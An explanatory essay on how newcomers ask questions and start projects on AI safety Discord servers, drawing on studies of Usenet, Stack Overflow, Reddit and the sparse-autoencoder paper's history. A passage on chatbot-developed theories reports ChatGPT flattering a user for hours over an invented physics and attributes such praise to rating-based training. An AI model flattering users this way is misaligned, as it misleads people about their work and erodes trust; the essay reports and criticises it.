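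Both experiments counted replies but did not assess their quality, and both were too small to show reliably whether technical groups behaved differently. Still, most advice on asking questions rests on much weaker evidence. If the 55% increase applied to the general channel in the table, the average number of answers would rise from 1 to 1.55 and the chance of getting no answer would fall from 37% to 21%.

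A vague request leaves people to work out what the person wants, though it can feel more polite because they are free to respond however they like. In a well-known guide cited in the 2010 paper, Eric Raymond and Rick Moen warn that the busiest people, who are often the most knowledgeable, avoid open-ended questions because answering them might take any amount of time. TWIML has the same complaint about questions like "does anyone know about this tool?" Somebody probably does, but they can't help until they know the problem.

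#### An example

Activation patching is a way to find out which parts of a model matter for a task. The researcher runs the model on two slightly different sentences, copies the activations of one part from the first run into the second, and checks whether the model's answer changes. A newcomer having trouble with this might write:

> Has anyone here done activation patching? I'm getting weird results with GPT-2 and not sure what's going on.

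A version that people could answer might look like this:

> I'm patching attention heads in GPT-2 small, one at a time, to see which ones help it choose the right name at the end of a sentence. A few heads bring back the right name when my two sentences have the same number of tokens, but none do when one sentence is a token longer. This held for all ten pairs I tried. Do the sentences need to be the same length? The code is in cell 4 of the linked notebook. I've been reading this channel for a month and only found examples with equal lengths.

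The first version is about other people's experience, and a truthful answer would be "yes". The second is about the problem, and it specifies the exact model and the parts the newcomer is patching. The exact model matters because GPT-2 comes in several sizes. The parts matter because patching attention heads can give different results from patching other parts. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads.

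The most important change is replacing "weird results" with a case that works and a case that fails. Patching usually copies activations position by position, so if one sentence is longer, the words after the extra token no longer line up. Someone who knows this can see the likely cause at once. With ten pairs, a single strange sentence is unlikely to be the cause.

The question now has a short answer that a busy person could type on a phone. Anyone who suspects a different mistake can check the notebook, and TWIML likewise asks members to share code, error messages and what they have already tried. The last sentence mentions a month of reading, which helped on Usenet and saves others from pointing to a discussion the newcomer has already seen. It comes at the end because readers need to know the problem first.

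The second version takes perhaps half an hour longer to write, including the experiments. That extra work often solves the problem, since anyone who has compared equal and unequal lengths is already close to the answer. But a beginner may not realise that the number of tokens could matter, and then the vague version is the best they can do. This is why TWIML also encourages members to answer unclear questions by asking for the missing details.

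### Waiting and following up

Burke and colleagues looked at more than 200 million Usenet discussions and found that 96% of the opening messages that got a reply got it within 24 hours. If about 61% of messages eventually get a reply, as in their sample of newcomers, a message with no reply after a day has only about a 6% chance of getting one later.

TWIML tells its members that help may come in five minutes, but that an hour or a day is normal and a question about a rare tool may take several days. A research server may be somewhat slower, because fewer people can answer. Few people scroll back through a busy channel to look for unanswered questions, so after a day or two, doing something is probably better than waiting.

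The simplest way to follow up on an unanswered question is to reply to the original message with something new, such as a smaller example that still fails or the result of another test. This brings the question back into view and gives people a reason to look again. A message that only says "any ideas?" also brings it back, but gives readers no new information to help them answer. If the question was in the wrong channel, the newcomer can move it to a better one and leave a note in the old place so that two groups don't work on it separately.

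A question can go unanswered for many reasons, and most of them have little to do with the person who asked. The one member who knew the answer may have been asleep, or the question may have been so hard that nobody knew. A newcomer who later finds the solution can post it under the question in a minute, so the next person with the same problem can find it.

### Moving to a private message

If nobody in the channel answers, a newcomer may consider messaging one member directly. Markey's chat-room study and the email experiment both suggest that people respond better to a request addressed to them. Communities differ on whether such direct requests are acceptable. EleutherAI invites newcomers to send private messages to project leads. TWIML asks members not to message anyone privately without asking first. It also asks them not to tag well-known members in public questions, because the notification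 may wake someone who can't help.

The two rules conflict less than they seem to. EleutherAI's invitation is for people who want to join a project, and only the project lead can say whether it needs help. TWIML's rule is mainly about technical questions, which many members could answer and others could learn from. It also protects the people everyone would otherwise write to. Direct requests work partly because they are unusual, and a researcher who received them from two hundred newcomers would soon ignore most of them.

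It makes sense to ask technical questions in public first. If only one person can answer, perhaps because they wrote the code, the newcomer can send them a link to the public question and suggest that they answer there. This keeps the advantage of a personal request while letting others read the answer. Private messages suit sensitive matters, such as an unpublished idea or a worry about another member's behaviour.

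### Asking a chatbot instead

Chatbots now answer many questions that newcomers would otherwise have asked in a channel. The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported in 2024 that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most.

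Stack Overflow users asked 1,442 questions in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014, the site's busiest month, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. Chatbots probably explain much of the recent decline, since the kinds of question that disappeared fastest are those that chatbots could answer earliest. They can't explain the whole decline, because it began around 2014, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* points out.

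Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which kinds of questions these were. They randomly sampled 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025, mainly to study the programming language Python, and had an AI model rate the difficulty of each. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Almost all of the fall in easy questions was in subjects already discussed at length on the site, about which chatbots therefore had plenty of training data. The share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface, a new subject, grew nearly nineteenfold, though only to 0.15%.

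These are shares of a shrinking total, so they don't mean that people ask more hard questions than before. Over the two years to November 2023, Stack Overflow received about 75,000 questions a month. If 15% were advanced, that would be about 11,000 advanced questions a month. In July 2026 it received only 1,442 questions in total, so even if all of them were advanced, most of the hard questions have disappeared, though they have declined proportionally less than easy ones.

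The change also depends on who is asking. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compares the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after, both for people who had mostly asked questions and for people who had mostly answered them. After the release, the askers posted fewer questions. The answerers asked about as many as before, but more of their questions were about new and fast-growing subjects.

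Chatbots can now answer most questions about code, mathematics and published papers that come up on an AI safety server, including difficult ones. Newcomers still need people for questions whose answers nobody has written down where a chatbot can find them. For example, only a project's members know why they gave up on an approach last week, whether someone has already started the experiment a newcomer has in mind, or whether they would like help with it.

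Kim and colleagues point out that when a chatbot answers somebody in private, community members don't check the answer, and the exchange doesn't enter an archive that others can search. This hardly matters for a basic question about Python, because the next person can ask a chatbot too, but it matters more for a new research tool. If ten newcomers each get a chatbot to work around the same confusing error, the maintainers may never find out that the error exists, and nobody will notice if the workaround changes the results.

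Newcomers may also lose an easy way to speak for the first time, which a simple question used to give them. Burke and colleagues note that many questions in online groups are partly attempts to start a conversation. The replies show newcomers whether they are welcome. A small question was a bit like sewing on a button, an early task for the apprentice tailors Lave and Wenger describe. Someone who takes all their small questions to a chatbot may not post until they have a hard one or a project idea, and by then none of the people they need will have heard of them.

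Newcomers can avoid this and still use chatbots. They can use one to find the right search term, or to cut a failing program down to a few lines before posting it. When a chatbot fixes a problem they had with a tool that the server's members share, they can test the fix and post it in the tool's channel with a description of what went wrong. This gives the maintainers a chance to correct the fix, and the post makes a reasonable first message.

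## Who answers, and the rules they follow

Nobody on an open server has to answer a newcomer's first message. People who answer do so for various reasons, and the server's rules affect how many of them see the message and how they respond.

### Why people help strangers

EleutherAI's employees have the most obvious reason to answer questions, because EleutherAI aims to train aspiring researchers and help them grow "into independent researchers in their own right". Helping a promising newcomer is part of their job. But the small staff can't answer everyone on a large server, and they have their own research to do.

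Project leads often need more people, and someone who asks a sharp question about a project may have time to work on it. Ten minutes of explanation may bring in a contributor for six months. The maintainers of a tool such as TransformerLens also benefit from answering questions about it, because a confused user may have found a bug or a gap in the instructions. Both groups have much less reason to answer questions about other work, which is another argument for asking in a project's own channel.

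Many replies probably come from people only slightly ahead of the newcomer. They remember which step recently confused them, and explaining it tests whether they understand it. They may also want to help because others helped them, or to become known to people who could later choose them as collaborators. Interesting questions can also attract experts, who might reply to a post about a strange result but ignore a request for general advice.

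These motives are plausible, but there is little direct evidence about which of them matter most on AI safety servers.

### A study of help on Discord

The closest direct study of help on a technical Discord server is from outside AI. *Twitch Third-Party Developers' Support Seeking and Provision Practices on Discord* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines TwitchDev, a server for people who build tools for the live-streaming site Twitch. Volunteers run the server, and over 2,000 people take part on an average day. Most of the developers are independent, though some Twitch employees are members.

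Cai and colleagues collected 45,376 messages sent in the main channel, the lobby, from October 2018 to April 2023. They removed common words such as "the", then discarded every message with fewer than ten words remaining, which left 8,219. A topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, identified eight topics. The researchers kept the four most closely related to asking and helping and labelled all 3,375 messages in them by hand. Two researchers separately labelled the same 200 messages, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

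Developers asked about seven topics: their Twitch accounts, how long Twitch's support team took to reply, that team's failings, technical problems, law and policy, where to start learning, and hardware. In one exchange, a developer had 24 hours to respond to a copyright complaint about images from Twitch's own programming interface. One member asked who had sent the complaint and pointed out that Twitch didn't own the copyright. Another suggested writing to Twitch's legal department and questioned whether the complaint made sense. Neither gave a full answer, but together they gave the developer a good start, as the theory of distributed mentoring would predict.

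Cai and colleagues also found seven roles among the helpers. One person could play several of them.

| Role | What the helper did |
|---|---|
| Instructor | Gave step-by-step directions, for example for getting help from Twitch |
| Explainer | Explained how software worked, or what the server could and couldn't help with |
| Adviser | Gave tips from experience, such as avoiding a video quality that some viewers' connections can't handle |
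| Redirector | Sent people to a support form, another server or another website |
| Socialiser | Chatted and discussed meeting at conventions |
| Conflict facilitator | Calmed arguments, often by summarising the main points |
| Complimenter | Praised other people's ideas and thanked those who had helped |

A university supervisor does most of this too, apart from calming arguments between strangers. On a server, different people can do different parts of the work, and some of it needs little expertise. A member who can't debug a program that a newcomer is using can still tell them which channel its author reads.

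But redirection did not always help. Many developers had come to Discord because Twitch's support team was slow, and some had waited weeks for a reply. Only Twitch could fix account problems, so members sent these developers back to the support form they had already tried. A bot did the same when a message looked like a request for Twitch's support. The Twitch employees on the server could have helped, but the server did not encourage them to handle support requests. Cai and colleagues suggest that somebody should collect common problems and take them to Twitch.

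Research servers have one advantage because the people who wrote a tool or ran an experiment are often in the channel. A similar loop could still arise between servers. If a beginner asks about an EleutherAI model and EleutherAI's members send them to a learning community, people there may well send them back.

The study is more informative about the kinds of help on a server than about how common each kind is. Cai and colleagues do not report how often each role appeared or how many questions got a useful answer. Their filter discarded 82% of the messages, probably including many short replies such as "try updating it first", which may be the most common kind of help. The bot may also have distorted the sample, because its automatic message contains "quest", "luck" and "friends", which are among the words that characterise the chosen topics.

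Still, one message in the study is good evidence that people on Discord learn from help given to others. A developer thanked the community for the many answers they had found by searching, "never having to post a question myself".

### Public answers, early work and blunt criticism

Phang and colleagues explain that EleutherAI's members work in public by convention, unless they have a reason not to. A newcomer's mistakes are therefore as public as the answers, so how people criticise those mistakes matters more.

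Another common expectation is that people show some work before they ask for collaborators. An idea alone rarely attracts much interest, especially from someone nobody knows. A short program, a first result or a detailed plan with the relevant papers does better. Many volunteer projects are never finished, and regular members have seen many people propose one and then disappear. A week's work suggests that the person will still be there next month, and it gives others something specific to check. The expectation can still seem unfair to newcomers who want collaborators because they can't do the work alone.

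Researchers also tend to criticise each other's work more bluntly than fan-fiction readers do. This can be kind, because a newcomer whose experiment can't distinguish between two explanations is better off hearing so in the first week than after three months. But criticism from many people can be overwhelming, even when each person's comments are reasonable.

Stack Overflow's *Building Community Inclusivity* (2019) says that when newcomers break the site's rules, "a dozen people pointing out your errors feels terrible" even if everyone is neutral, and that it is a poor way to get someone to improve a question. Experienced users complained that others called them unfriendly when they were only trying to help. Both groups may be right, because each critic writes only one mild comment while the newcomer reads all twelve. The fan-fiction studies would not have revealed this drawback of distributed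 mentoring, since the reviews in them were mostly positive. On Discord, members can reduce the problem by adding an emoji to a criticism they agree with instead of repeating it.

Stack Overflow (2018) admitted that newcomers to its site received condescending comments and that some members scolded people for answering weak questions. The scolding may do more lasting damage than the condescension because it discourages people who are willing to help.

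Newcomers may then copy the tone they find. *Quick, Community-Specific Learning* (Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak, 2020) found that newcomers to political groups on Reddit adjusted their behaviour until they nearly matched each group's usual level of toxicity. They kept posting toxic comments in other political groups at the same rate as before. If research servers work the same way, a politeness rule will have little effect when the best-known members ignore it.

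### Should beginners ask somewhere else?

EleutherAI describes its server as "not really a place for beginners" to learn about AI. It encourages beginners to lurk and also recommends the servers of LearnAITogether and fast.ai, which offers a free course.

The founder of the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord created it partly as an alternative to AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on safety projects, after noticing that many people who wanted to do interpretability research could not get in. At the camp, 46 people had made the same interpretability project their first choice, and a shortage of proposed projects was one of the main bottlenecks. EleutherAI already had active interpretability channels, but the founder thought they did not suit small projects and noted that EleutherAI discouraged beginner questions. The new server was meant to let people organise their own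 projects, share learning resources and ask for advice.

EleutherAI's policy makes sense given how long it could take to answer beginners' questions. Its server had about 22,000 members when the new one opened. If one in a hundred had asked a beginner's question each week, spending ten minutes on each answer would have taken about 37 hours a week, roughly one person's full-time job. Experts may also stop reading a research channel that fills up with questions about installing software, and then beginners couldn't learn from them.

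The main objection is that the policy sends people who most need expert help to places with the fewest experts. Members of a beginners' server can explain how a neural network learns, but they may not know whether a research idea is worth pursuing. People also have to decide for themselves whether they are beginners, so the rule may select for confidence as much as for skill. A cautious physicist with ten years of research experience may stay silent, while an overconfident student posts anyway.

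Stack Overflow had the same argument for years. One of its founders recalls in *Strange and maddening rules* (Joel on Software, 2018) that people often debated whether the site needed to accept questions from novices. A well-known member had written a checklist for asking questions, but many novices never found it, and others had an urgent problem and no patience for what the founder calls "some nerd's complicated protocol".

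Chatbots now answer most basic questions, which weakens the arguments both for and against turning beginners away. Beginners lose less than they used to when they are turned away, but experts also have fewer of these questions to worry about. The questions beginners still have are more likely to be about what to try next or whether a result means anything, which is where an expert is most useful. It would probably make more sense now to divide servers by type of question than by who is asking. Members could redirect questions that a manual or chatbot can answer, and welcome questions about the server's own research from anyone who has read enough to ask them.

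### Does it help to post the rules?

Newcomers can follow a server's rules only if they see them. The best evidence on whether seeing the rules matters comes from an experiment on r/science, a Reddit community for discussing scientific papers, which had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators in 2016. In the month before the experiment, moderators removed about 52% of newcomers' comments.

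*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) randomly assigned 2,190 discussions over 29 days to appear with or without a message about the rules at the top. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the message welcomed readers, warned that moderators would remove jokes, abuse, medical advice and off-topic comments, and mentioned the number of moderators. The moderators changed the site's display so that they could not see which discussions had the message, which kept them from judging those discussions differently.

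The discussions received 62,457 comments, including 18,264 from newcomers. The message increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average. It also raised the chance that a newcomer's comment followed the rules by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5%. *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*, the 2019 journal article on the experiment, suggests that visible rules may encourage newcomers to take part by reassuring people who stay away because they fear harassment. Some people had feared that strict rules would put newcomers off.

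But the rules may also have given the moderators more work, as Matias acknowledges. Suppose newcomers post 100 comments in a set of discussions without the message. Moderators would accept about 52 and remove about 48. With the message, newcomers would post 170 comments in the same discussions, and moderators would accept about 103 and remove about 67. The number of accepted comments nearly doubles, while the number removed rises by about 40%. These figures are approximate because the calculation combines two averages, but a small server with three volunteer moderators might want to prepare for the extra comments.

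Matias could not tell whether the message changed people's behaviour or attracted different people. For a research server, it matters more whether the result would carry over at all. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that it would. The researchers showed 4,081 participants an imitation social media feed and tested seven kinds of message, including reminders of what other people do and approve of. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts.

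The two results may differ because r/science posted specific rules at the top of each discussion and moderators enforced them, whereas participants in the later experiment saw a general message when they entered an artificial site. If so, a short note at the top of each channel about what belongs there would work better on a research server than a general appeal to be considerate. A server could test this easily by showing the note in randomly chosen weeks.

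### Help before a question becomes public

Newcomers can learn what a community expects from its posted rules, but not whether their own question meets the standard. For *We Don't Do That Here* (2018), Denae Ford, Lustig, Banks and Parnin set up a mentoring scheme on Stack Overflow to give newcomers that feedback before strangers could vote on their questions.

When a novice was about to post a question, the site sometimes offered help from a mentor. Novices who accepted entered a chat room, where a mentor could read their draft and suggest changes but could not edit it. The mentors' job was to improve questions, not to answer them. They worked in shifts and had their own chat room, where they decided who would help each novice and compared notes afterwards.

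Ford's fuller account, *Identity-Based Signals and E-Mentorship to Support Engagement in Online Programming Communities* (2019), shows how few people used the mentoring. Over 33 days, 63 volunteer mentors took part, and the site offered help to 71,068 novices. Of those novices, 520 entered a chat room and 271 (fewer than 4 in every 1,000 offered help) talked to a mentor and then posted a question.

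| Votes on the question | Mentored novices | Novices who declined help |
|---|---|---|
| More up than down | 25% | 18% |
| Balanced | 49% | 51% |
| More down than up | 25% | 30% |

The average score of mentored questions was also 50% higher. Both differences were statistically significant, but novices chose whether to accept help, and those willing to wait for a mentor may have written better questions anyway. Ford looked at the drafts and found the usual faults of questions that go unanswered, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Offering help at random and comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't would remove the problem, but so few people accept that the thousands who declined would dilute any effect until it was undetectable.

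Even if mentoring caused the whole difference, it produced only about 19 more well-received questions among the 271, a modest return for 63 mentors. But the 26 novices who answered a survey mostly found the help useful and said they would recommend it. Some solved their problem while trying to explain it to the mentor.

Much of the advice was about things an outsider could hardly guess. Mentors suggested clearer titles, showed people how to format code, asked for missing details and moved questions to more suitable sites. They also told novices to delete greetings and thanks, which many Stack Overflow users consider clutter. One grateful novice hoped that "this time people won't attack me".

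The scheme also gives some evidence about why people help. One of the five mentors Ford interviewed reasoned that novices who had a good first experience would later ask better questions, which would attract better answers. Mentors often looked up the novices they had helped to see how their questions had done, and Ford recommends making this easier. A newcomer on a research server can take a minute to tell a helper whether the advice worked, which may be the only reward the helper gets.

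Ford's design departs from the principle that people should ask in public. Only people in the chat rooms see the novice's draft, though these may include several mentors who are watching without taking part. The finished question and its answers are public. A research server could copy this with a small channel for drafts. Chatbots can now comment on a draft's wording and formatting, so the people in the channel could concentrate on the research.

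### Research theories written with chatbots

Since 2025, researchers and moderators have had to deal with a different kind of newcomer, who has spent weeks developing a theory with a chatbot and believes it is a major discovery. A few may be right, but most have not made a major discovery, even though the chatbot told them they had.

Futurism's *Crazy Train* describes one such conversation. ChatGPT spent nearly five hours helping a user invent a new physics called "The Orion Equation". When the user wanted a break because they were "going crazy thinking about this", ChatGPT replied that some of history's greatest ideas had come from people outside academia. That is true, but it isn't evidence that the equation is correct.

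This happens partly because companies have trained chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people like praise. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may also bring the theory into a new one, so starting again may not get a fresh opinion. And since the conversation is private, nobody else is there to object.

AI safety communities are a natural place to take a theory developed with a chatbot. A reader commenting on *Folie à Machine*, an essay about chatbots and false beliefs, noted that such theories often share themes such as AI sentience, the liberation of AI systems, and harmony. Someone with a theory about conscious AI will look for AI researchers. Experts often don't answer emails from strangers, but anyone can post on an open server. Someone can produce forty pages of confident prose in an evening, while a specialist might need a day to find every mistake in them.

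#### How moderators respond

AI safety servers have published little about how they handle these posts, and the clearest statements come from neighbouring communities. *Prohibited*, a notice on the forum of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, bans "AI slop". Moderators there remove repetitive AI-written stories without technical depth, as well as unedited chatbot output that doesn't invite technical discussion.

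The hobby programming site Cemetech lets members use chatbots privately, but they must mark any chatbot text they post, and the post has to make sense without it. People who use machine translation must include the original text. The site's reason is that nobody "should be expected to interact with machine-generated content".

Cemetech's rule seems better for a research server. The DeepLearning.AI rule requires a moderator to judge technical depth, which is hardest in the cases that matter. Under Cemetech's rule, a moderator can ask the newcomer to explain the main claim in their own words, and other members can judge the explanation. People can easily evade the rule by hiding their use of a chatbot, but someone who doesn't understand their own theory will struggle when others ask about it.

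#### Checks before posting

LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, lists the submissions its moderators reject, which include theories co-written with chatbots. A 2025 guide by one of its members for people with such theories recommends an easy first check, which is to give the theory to a leading chatbot they have not discussed it with, with memory and personal settings turned off. The guide advises them not to present the work as their own, because chatbots tend to flatter the person asking. It also advises deciding in advance how seriously to take the verdict, because otherwise it is tempting to show a bad review to the original chatbot, which may well explain it away.

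The harder check is to test a prediction that could prove the theory wrong. The person writes down a specific, measurable hypothesis and what existing theories would predict instead, registers the prediction publicly, and only then runs the experiment. If the prediction holds, they write the shortest possible account of the theory, link to the data and ask politely for criticism.

Readers of the guide raised good objections. One tried the first check on an old essay of their own, which argued that ageing is largely a side effect of the body's defences against cancer and which they said had the flavour of a crank theory. One leading chatbot called it masterful, another found it moderately original, and a third gave it two out of ten for novelty because biologists had studied the idea for decades. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but the disagreement is a reason to ask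 more than one. Searching for earlier work on the same idea is probably a more reliable test of originality than asking a chatbot whether it is new.

Others objected to the second check, pointing out that plenty of good science begins with observations and no hypothesis, and that some theories are valuable because they explain known facts more simply. The guide's author largely agreed but kept the strict version, because people who have been misled would be quick to decide that they were exceptions. That is reasonable for a guide that people apply to themselves, but it would be a bad rule for moderators, who would have to reject a good deal of theoretical work.

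#### The risk of dismissing a sound idea

Moderators can't read every long theory carefully, so they rely on signs such as grand claims, unfamiliar vocabulary and chatbot-style prose. These signs are useful on average but can mislead. Serious researchers use chatbots too, and someone who writes in a second language may have used one only to correct grammar. Newcomers with unusual backgrounds may not know the field's usual terms even when their reasoning is sound.

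Warnings can also discourage the wrong people. One reader recognised their own project in the guide's description and felt humiliated. They had already written to experts without getting a reply, and they didn't want to post the idea publicly in case it was good. They carried on alone, though by then they most needed an outside opinion, favourable or not.

A moderator can respond to such a post, rather than delete it, by asking for one prediction that the theory makes and its rivals don't, or one worked example that fits on a page. For a purely theoretical idea, the moderator can ask which known problem it solves. The request takes a minute to write, and a newcomer with a sound idea should be able to answer it fairly quickly. A newcomer without one may discover the problem while trying, or may send another long document, in which case the moderator can close the discussion with far fewer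 misgivings.

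## From a conversation to a joint research project

A newcomer can learn a lot from other people's answers, but eventually needs to work on a project to learn to do research. On an open server, projects usually begin in the same channels where people ask questions, so someone who has asked and answered a few already knows some of the people involved.

### The usual steps at EleutherAI

EleutherAI members start community projects themselves rather than having them assigned. Phang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that any member could do this, usually because of a new paper, a new finding or a question that an earlier project had left open. While members discuss an idea, a newcomer can ask whether a result would hold for another model, or mention that somebody has already tried the idea. They can also see which ideas experienced members want to test and which they quickly drop. Phang and colleagues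 think people take these discussions more seriously because an experiment may soon follow.

One person often runs the first experiment. A newcomer can sensibly start by repeating a published result on a small model and then changing one thing, because the paper shows roughly what numbers to expect. Posting the code lets others build on it. After EleutherAI members shared a notebook for VQGAN-CLIP, a method for making pictures from written descriptions, other people produced many variants, some better than the original. Some experiments get no reaction, and the person who ran them can drop the idea or continue alone.

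If people are interested, the person with the experiment recruits volunteers and becomes the project lead. Joining at this point is easier than starting a project, since the lead already has a question and some working code. A newcomer can ask for a task that one person could finish in a week or two. They will also see how the lead divides a broad question into separate tasks, which is hard to learn from a finished paper.

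Once the plan is definite, the team can ask for a share of EleutherAI's compute. The team has to estimate how much it needs, and a newcomer can do this by timing one small run and multiplying by the number of runs. After seeing the total, the team may decide to drop the runs that wouldn't change its conclusions.

A project may also get its own channel at this stage. Phang and colleagues compare such a channel to an informal newsletter, because members who aren't on the team read the updates and sometimes offer to fix a problem or share their expertise. A newcomer can follow the whole project there, including the failed runs, and volunteer for jobs they can do.

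The team announces the finished work to the whole server. Shortly before the announcement, newcomers can still help by running the code on a fresh computer or reading the draft for gaps. They can also compare the draft with the discussion in the channel to see which claims the team gave up, and why.

### A paper on sparse autoencoders

Projects don't always follow this order. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues produced the well-known interpretability paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) partly on EleutherAI's server, but two of them had working code before they got there. Their project is easy to follow because they published intermediate results for months.

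#### The problem and the method

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron does. One explanation, which researchers call superposition, is that a model represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons. Each feature would then be a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns would overlap. This can work because only a few features are active at any moment.

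A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It takes the model's activations at one point, a list of numbers **x**, and converts them into a longer list **c**, which gives the strength of each possible feature. It then tries to rebuild the original list from those strengths. Calling the rebuilt list **x̂**, training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁.

The first term is large when the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths, so it pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time. A larger α gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy.

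To check whether a person could make sense of the features, the team had GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active and describe what the passages had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity in other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one layer of a small model scored between −0.11 and 0.57. One of the higher-scoring features responded to the letter W and words beginning with it.

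In the model's early layers, these features scored well above single neurons and features from other methods on average, but the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. The rebuilt activations also lost information. When the team substituted them for one layer's original activations, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, meaning it predicted text less well.

#### How the team formed

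The idea came from Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had tried the method at the company Conjecture. It worked on artificial data, but they struggled to apply it to real language models. In *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, they wrote that they had since found little time for the project.

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs then repeated the experiment on artificial data. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so they wrote their own and published it. In their post, *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, they thanked Sharkey for answering questions and invited anyone interested in similar work to get in touch. About two weeks later, they reported in *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* that they had also reproduced Conjecture's main results on very small language models.

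This was a good way for relatively unknown researchers to start. They had a published result to compare theirs with, and anyone who doubted their version could run the code. They also worked on something its originators wanted done but had no time for, which probably made Sharkey, who later became a co-author, more willing to help.

Robert Huben wrote *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, about Conjecture's report, with help from Riggs and Cunningham. It appeared in June 2023 in Huben's newsletter, *From AI to ZI*, and a research update by Huben followed later that month. Writing the explanation was partly research, since Huben had to check each step and ended up disagreeing with the original authors about one of their graphs. They thought the graph could identify the right number of features, but Huben pointed out that an autoencoder with too few features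 had the best score.

Also in June, Cunningham opened a thread in EleutherAI's channel for community research projects, and the work moved there. The core of the team had therefore formed before the project reached the server. EleutherAI gave them compute, a place to work and more people to talk to.

#### What happened in public

In July, Riggs posted an early result titled *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. A monosemantic feature has a single meaning. One feature seemed to respond to dollar signs that open a mathematical formula in LaTeX, a typesetting system. But it might have responded to any dollar sign, so Riggs put different words in front of the same text. Words about mathematics made the feature more active, while "sold" made it much less active.

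Riggs warned that this example might not be typical and then spent about two minutes on each of 70 features. The post describes two failed analyses and links to the project's Discord channel for anyone who wanted to continue or repeat the work. In it, Riggs thanked Wes Gurnee for choosing the dollar-sign feature and Neel Nanda for pushing for a more rigorous analysis of it. Nora Belrose, who led EleutherAI's interpretability research, and two later co-authors discussed the results. Each adviser gave only a little help, as the theory of distributed mentoring would predict, but they were much more expert than the average fan fiction reviewer.

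The project needed little compute. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so testing all six layers of the smaller model with five autoencoder sizes and five values of α would take at most 150 hours, or about six days, on one processor. CoreWeave supplied the computing through EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave credits for the automatic descriptions. The models and most of the text came from earlier EleutherAI projects, the models from the Pythia suite and the text from the Pile.

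The clearest example of strangers improving the paper came after it was announced. In a comment on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, a reader pointed out that the draft had no related work section and mostly cited other AI safety teams, then listed seven papers from the wider literature. Cunningham replied that not knowing them suggested "a big hole in my knowledge" and promised to add more background. A later version has a related work section that cites three of the seven. A supervisor in a machine learning department might have caught the omission earlier, but a group of newcomers working mostly with other safety researchers could easily have missed it.

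Public checking can be very quick. Another release, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, went up one night and soon included a note that a reader had found a significant error in the code. Its authors ran new tests and found that one of their training techniques had not worked as intended, but that the autoencoders were still quite good.

Riggs and Ewart also published a list of further research ideas, *Sparse Autoencoders Future Work*. In the comments, one reader asked for trained autoencoders that others could use, and Riggs linked to some. Another wanted to get involved and said they would write on the Discord channel. By October 2026, there was enough research on the method for a critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026).

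### Whose paper was it?

The question came up in the comments on *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue between the LessWrong users habryka and OliviaJ. EleutherAI's head had mentioned the paper as an example of the institute's recent work. This surprised a reader, who had thought that people at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did most of it. The acknowledgements listed EleutherAI only as a source of compute, much as they listed OpenAI for providing credits.

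EleutherAI's head answered that the work had moved to the server in June and that three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as their affiliation. EleutherAI gives volunteers that option on any work it organises. By then the server had a channel for follow-up work, and more than half a dozen people were working on two more of Cunningham's ideas.

The table combines the affiliations and funding in the paper with the announcement's list of whom to ask about each part.

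| Author | Affiliation on the paper | Support named in the paper | Part of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | EleutherAI and MATS | MATS | Automatic descriptions; some of the experiments on neurons |
| Aidan Ewart | EleutherAI and Bristol AI Safety Centre | None | Changing which name a model predicts |
| Logan Riggs | EleutherAI | Long-Term Future Fund | Individual features and the links between them |
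| Robert Huben | None | Open Philanthropy | Not listed |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | None | Not listed; co-author of the original idea |

The reader was wrong about Apollo, where only Sharkey worked. Calling the paper "EleutherAI's work" is also a little misleading if it suggests that EleutherAI employed the authors or chose their question. Ewart was a mathematics undergraduate. Cunningham was in MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and Cunningham's *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* describes its results as a product of the programme's summer 2023 group. MATS now lists the paper as a fellow's work, and EleutherAI lists it among its own.

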